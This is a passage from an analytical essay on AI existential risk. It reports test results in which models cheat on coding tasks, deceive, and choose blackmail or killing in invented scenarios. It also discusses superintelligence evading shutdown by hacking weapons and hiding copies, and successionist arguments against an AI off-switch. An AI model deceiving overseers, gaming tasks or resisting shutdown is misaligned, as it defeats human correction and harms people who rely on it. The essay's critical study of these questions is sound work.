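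Barnett and colleagues reply that harmful behavior of this kind is rare. A commenter on their essay complained that people dismiss such demonstrations as artificial, when they are meant only to show that the behavior is plausible. Both can be right, because an invented scenario can show that a model will do something without showing how often it would.

Similar failures predate language models. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a Lego robot for any action that kept it on a track, expecting it to complete the circuit. It learned to drive back and forth along one straight stretch.

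These results support part of the premise about goals. Developers don't want their models to cheat or deceive, but training sometimes produces models that do. But cheating on a coding task isn't the same as wanting power, and a model may cheat or deceive without having any lasting goal. The invented killing scenario bears only slightly on the premise about gaining power, because it tested what models would choose to do, not whether they could overcome people trying to stop them.

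The tests provide little evidence about the least disputed premise, that AI will surpass human abilities. Even the skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration mostly accepted it. The tests also don't show whether losing control would be catastrophic. A system could be deceptive and still have the modest concern for human welfare that Cappelen and colleagues think might be enough to prevent extinction.

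The results also help distinguish between versions of the argument. In 2020 Garfinkel expected that if progress was gradual, people would see minor deceptions long before dangerous ones, just as children lie badly and get caught. That is roughly what has happened, and it fits the newer, gradual arguments better than a treacherous turn in which the first serious deception is also the last. But people only count the deceptions they catch, so they would also see mostly clumsy ones if some models had become good at deceiving them.

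Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released each one, observed its problems and fixed them in later versions. They expect the same cycle to keep working as AI becomes more powerful. But the cycle depends on developers seeing what goes wrong, which would be harder with a model that was good at deception.

Selection also affects which results people hear about. A transcript of a model threatening blackmail will spread further than a table of uneventful runs. Suppose researchers run a model 500 times and publicize the worst case. A model that cheats 1% of the time has a 99% chance of cheating at least once, and one that cheats half the time is almost certain to. The likelihood ratio is about 1.01, so one shocking transcript hardly helps to tell the two models apart. The rate of cheating is much more informative,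 provided the testers chose the scenarios in advance and report every model's results.

If test scenarios make cheating unusually tempting, even the rate of cheating doesn't show how often a model would cheat in ordinary use. Testers who worry about AI may also look hardest for bad behavior. Companies have the opposite incentive when they test their own products, and they can keep the results private if they never announce the model.

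## Has selection shaped the arguments that dismiss the danger?

Companies that sell AI have a reason to welcome arguments that it is safe. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares the industry to the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes weren't addictive. He thinks people whose salaries and stock options depend on AI will find it very hard to accept that their product may need regulation. Their financial interests are a reason to examine their arguments closely, but don't show that the arguments are wrong. Those interests also don't fully determine what people in the industry say, since several chief executives signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

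Where the arguments circulate may matter as much as who gains from them. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that critics of the risk mostly write opinion pieces, give interviews and post on social media, and that hardly any scholarly papers make their case in detail. An argument that specialists would reject can do well in opinion columns for years because few readers see a reply.

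Some critics say that AI will never be capable enough to pose the danger. Others say that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harm AI does now, or that predictions of doom have always failed. A smaller group accepts that AI may replace humanity and thinks this would be good, or at least that nobody can prevent it.

### What AI supposedly can't do

A language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, so it might recombine human ideas very well and still never devise a plan good enough to defeat the people who can switch it off. If so, the argument that AI is dangerous fails at its first premise, that AI systems will plan and act more effectively than people do.

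Yampolskiy's list of common objections includes the claim that AI can't generate novel plans. He also quotes writers who said that only someone who didn't understand human intelligence could picture a computer with more imagination, wisdom or intuition than a person. AI systems found previously unknown results in cryptography in 2026, which is evidence against the claim about novelty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that after recent advances in the field, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. These results don't show that AI is wiser than people, which is too vague to test, or that it could carry out a long plan against people who resist.

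Another objection on the list is that AI can't improve itself. Taken literally, this is hard to defend now that AI systems help people write the software for their successors. But a cycle of improvement that needs no people was still a forecast in November 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that people in San Francisco discuss it as perhaps only a few months away. Yampolskiy also lists the objection that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years off. Nobody can refute that before superintelligence arrives, but people who believed it should have expected much slower progress than has occurred.

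A skeptic should lose confidence after surprises like these. Suppose someone is 90% sure that AI has a deep limit, and names a task as a test. If the limit exists, AI has a 5% chance of doing the task in the next few years, and if it doesn't, the chance is 50%. When AI does the task, the skeptic's confidence in the limit should drop to 47%. A second, independent surprise with the same odds should reduce it to 8%. Someone who stays at 90% and names a new task each time is keeping the conclusion while changing the reasons for it, which is one sign of selection. The innocent explanation is that the skeptic never put much weight on the earlier tasks, or learned from each one where the real limit lies.

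The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration mostly doubted later steps rather than relying on this argument. So the popular reason for dismissing the danger is not the one that people who studied the danger found strongest.

It is hard to say how widely people still repeat the refuted versions. Mowshowitz wrote in December 2026 that anyone who says AI will only do a certain list of things "is reasoning from a bad premise", so he presumably still meets such people. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) dismisses the worriers differently, by treating people who expect catastrophe and people who expect abundance as rival sects of one movement that believes big technological change is coming soon. This criticism is weaker now that the change has come. Many people may also think AI can't do much because they tried a weak chatbot a few years ago and haven't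 tried a good one since.

### Arguments that survive faster progress

One reason for calm, even if AI is powerful, is that people may be slow to adopt it. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than what came before, and kept mostly using another company's model. If businesses and governments take up AI slowly, they will have time to notice problems. But slow adoption wouldn't help much if the danger came from a system inside the company that built it.

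Swoboda and colleagues examine two more arguments of this type. According to the argument from human frailty, AI can threaten humanity only through human weaknesses such as recklessness, selfishness or bad regulation. On this view, people already have good reasons to correct these weaknesses, so they needn't spend much on studying AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues agree that correcting them would reduce many serious risks. But they doubt that this makes research on takeovers unnecessary, since it may be how people learn which weaknesses matter most. And if every bad decision about technology counts as human frailty, the premise is true of all technological harm and gives no guidance about AI.

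The checkpoints argument is that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent doomsday computer was "don't build one". If people do build one, it will depend on them for electricity and chips until the whole economy runs without human workers. They can also refuse it access to weapons, or switch it off.

Swoboda and colleagues think the later chances would help little, because a superintelligent system could hack into weapons systems, manipulate people and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to shut it down. Their reply relies on defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. It is a good reply to the idea that people could always switch off such a system, but it doesn't apply to weaker systems that might come first and give people practice.

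They find the earliest chance more promising, but people would have to recognize a dangerous system in advance and then cooperate. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models, and no leading company joined. One of the paper's authors works at that institute, but anyone can check what the companies did.

The best-known version of the checkpoints argument, that somebody will notice and switch the AI off, is also the weakest. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, said roughly this in 2016. By 2023 he was warning that AI posed an existential risk, mainly through misuse. A gap between the popular version and the strongest one is a sign of selection, but it may also arise because interviews leave little time to discuss chip supplies.

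### Present harms and future ones

Another common complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, invasions of privacy and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Someone can make this argument without denying the danger. Legislators have limited time, and a company may prefer a debate about machines that don't exist to one about the product it sells. Even a real danger could then get more than its share of attention, so the argument can't show that the danger is unreal.

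Swoboda and colleagues split the complaint into claims they could check. One is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. Another is that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing risks down. A third is that it leads politicians to neglect present harms, but California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models.

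They conclude that the complaint is largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. Their evidence doesn't rule out that attention to present harms grew alongside talk of extinction but is still lower than it would have been without that talk. An experiment can test for this by comparing people who have just read such talk with people who haven't.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

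In the first experiment, the headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, the increases were 0.25 and 0.12 points, and the smaller one was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

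One result did suggest that reading about existential threats distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than an existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

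This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about budgets and legislative time, where giving more to one risk can leave less for the other. Participants could rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them.

A related argument is about power rather than public concern. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. The experiments don't test this argument, so critics who still make it aren't repeating a refuted claim. People also have a fairly good chance of finding out if they are wrong about the distraction argument, because if lawmakers neglect biased software, the people it harms can complain.

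### Prophecies that failed

People have predicted the end of the world many times, and it hasn't ended. Someone who knows nothing else about a new prediction of this kind has good reason to doubt it. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post answering this argument, accepts it as valid but weak.

A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how strong the evidence from past false alarms is. If something has failed to happen in *n* trials, its chance of happening in the next one is 1/(*n* + 2) by this rule. After 100 false alarms, the chance that the next alarm is true is about 1%. That is far below what many worriers believe, but a 1% chance of extinction would still be a serious danger.

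The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used a version of this argument about technology. In a 2023 debate he pointed out that Socrates distrusted writing, and that people once thought train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at speed. Such lists collect foolish warnings because they make good stories, and leave out correct ones, such as the warning that airships were unsafe for passengers. A fair test would start with all the warnings about new technologies and count how many came true.

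Extinction creates a further problem because nobody would be left to remember a correct prediction of it. Suppose humanity has developed 20 technologies. If each had a 10% chance of wiping it out, people would survive all 20 only 12% of the time. If each had a 0.1% chance, they would survive 98% of the time. In both cases, the survivors would remember only false alarms. Treated as ordinary evidence, survival favors the safer history by about eight to one. But some people argue that it favors neither, because only survivors can ask the question, and philosophers disagree about who is right. Near misses and smaller disasters are more useful evidence because people live to record them.

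Will Petillo, who contributed to *Memetic Judo #1*, suggests counting only the warnings that many relevant experts supported. He lists overpopulation, the hole in the ozone layer, climate change and nuclear war, and considers only overpopulation a false alarm. In the other cases, he argues, people reduced the danger because they took the warnings seriously. He made the list from memory, and some of these threats were unlikely to kill everyone, but a disaster that people prevented is still easy to mistake for a false alarm.

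One commenter defended the original argument by arguing that most machines break when first run at full power, and that most promises that a new machine will change the world have been false. An AI that never crashes and outwits everyone on the first attempt would be a remarkable exception. The commenter thought this could happen but asked how anyone could be 90% sure of it. This is a fair objection to very high estimates of the danger, but it is weaker against moderate ones, because engineers repair machines that break and try again.

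The popular version of the argument leaves out the difference between a religious vision and a forecast that experts can examine. Selection could explain this, since the short version is funnier and easier to remember. But most people can't judge the forecasts themselves, and the rule of ignoring prophets of doom has worked for them all their lives. They won't have a chance to correct that rule if it fails for extinction.

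### Welcoming a successor

Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, acceptable or inevitable. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York where the organizer, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and have better experiences than any human can, he asked, shouldn't people let it? Some successionists add that favoring humans because they are human is a prejudice. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who compares AI systems to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn a child off.

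These arguments depend on AI systems having experiences, which nobody yet knows how to establish. They also don't show that the successor people are likely to build would be one worth having. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) accuses successionists of retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, even though their conclusion requires that the kind likely to happen by default be good.

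Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain why such a view would spread whether or not it is true. He starts with the discomfort that AI progress causes, especially among the people who build it. Most of them know the basic arguments that AI is dangerous and still work to make it more powerful, and almost nobody wants to be the villain. The prospect of becoming obsolete is sad even if AI is safe, and the prospect of extinction is dreadful. People also want to be on the winning side, and they have learned from a few centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that it may kill them.

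People then look for relief, though nobody directs the search. They reword and combine ideas, and the combinations that ease the discomfort spread among those who feel it. The ideal story for people who build AI would make them heroes on the right side of history and end in a good future. Some settle for saying that responsible people should build AI first, or that the risk is low. Kulveit considers successionism a less common result of the same search. His account resembles the marketplace of rationalizations, except that inner conflict creates the demand and nobody has to profit from meeting it.

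Successionists mostly reuse older ideas. Misanthropy and guilt about the environment make the end of humanity seem less of a loss. Campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals have made people wary of excluding anyone from moral concern, which now helps the case for AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationism movement, argues that the universe favors matter that captures and uses more energy, and that people should help this process along. Even if he is right about the physics, the fact that something tends to happen is no reason to want it. Kulveit also sees the Italian Futurists' love of power and speed in a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen.

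AI systems are a new way for these ideas to spread. A chatbot can take on a persona, a character with apparent beliefs, and users decide which personas to keep running and recommend. Where no company moderates them, Kulveit expects the successful ones to claim consciousness and make people feel protective, because their users then give them time and resources. AI companies, however, want products that seem harmless, and they often tell their models to deny being conscious. He therefore thinks most AI personas will spread milder ideas, such as a partnership between humans and AI, but says the overall effect is unclear.

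Kulveit's later post, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (2026), argues that ideas can't be too deadly if they need human carriers, and that this limit disappears for ideas that spread mainly among AI systems. His example is from 1856, when a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, around 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out.

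A commenter replied that most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa carriers, yet there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Without the limit, deadly ideas can survive, but selection favors them only if the harm helps them spread. Kulveit's more plausible example meets this condition, because the idea persuades people to pour their resources into spreading it through AI. Another commenter, from Belgium, trusted institutions to prevent the worst, since the police would still protect property and a government that let people starve would lose the next election. The post already contains the reply that the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle.

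### The same explanation for the other side

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that someone could write a very similar post about AI safety. He thought Kulveit should first have explained how groups of ideas spread in terms that both sides could accept, then argued against successionism, and only then discussed why people believe it. Ngo called it bad form to psychologize opponents before answering their arguments, and thought the post gave people another way to dismiss opponents in a dispute where each side already explains away the other's views.

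Kulveit replied that he had some of the same concerns about the spread of doom, but that Valentine's posts already covered them for LessWrong readers. He said readers struggle to see the point of an abstract account without an example, though he accepted that he could have used several. Kulveit's post does include a short appendix of arguments against successionism.

Ngo's point about symmetry is a good one, and another person in the thread gave an example. They wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might be the comfortable belief. If disaster is nearly certain, more bad news hardly hurts, and people who try to prevent the disaster and fail needn't think their failure made the difference.

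Another commenter thought that most successionists had reasoned their way to the view, and that explanations like this one could discredit almost any belief. Kulveit answered that hardly any philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that ethics is so difficult that people can find profound-sounding reasons for nearly any position. His claim about philosophers is an impression rather than a survey result, and his point about ethics applies equally to reasons for rejecting successionism.

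Another complaint was that people who write about memetics rarely make predictions that could fail, because they mostly want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong. Kulveit's account does imply such a prediction. He says the discomfort is greatest close to AI development, so successionism should be more common there, particularly among builders who think AI is dangerous. Vox found people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the symposium. That fits the prediction, but another explanation may be that people who already like the idea of a successor choose to work on AI.

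Two comments fit the account less well. One supporter of replacement, who didn't work in AI, reasoned that humanity would probably destroy itself anyway and AI would at least leave some intelligence behind. Another reader suspected that most successionists had never felt any sadness or fear to relieve, because they had always assumed that progress is good.

Teslo writes that outright successionism seems rare even in San Francisco, but has overheard people there say it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better replaced it. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, warns that the term leaves out people who reject the label but still want enhanced or uploaded versions of themselves to replace ordinary humans.

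A milder idea is more popular there. In a "handover", humanity survives but lets AI decide its future. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports this, and adds that the general public strongly dislikes it. The idea appeals to few outsiders, but it could still have high fitness inside a small community.

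Relief from guilt may not be the main reason people accept a handover. One AI builder told Teslo that a handover wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that nobody could stop superintelligence now and a handover was better than everyone dying. This account doesn't cast him as a hero. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the simpler explanation that most AI companies know people don't want a handover and have no better plan.

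The builder's belief that nobody can stop superintelligence also contradicts the checkpoints argument that people can stop it at almost any point. Different people usually make these two claims, so the contradiction doesn't suggest that either group is insincere. It would suggest insincerity if the same person told a worried audience that humans can always switch AI off and told regulators that somebody will build it no matter what they do.
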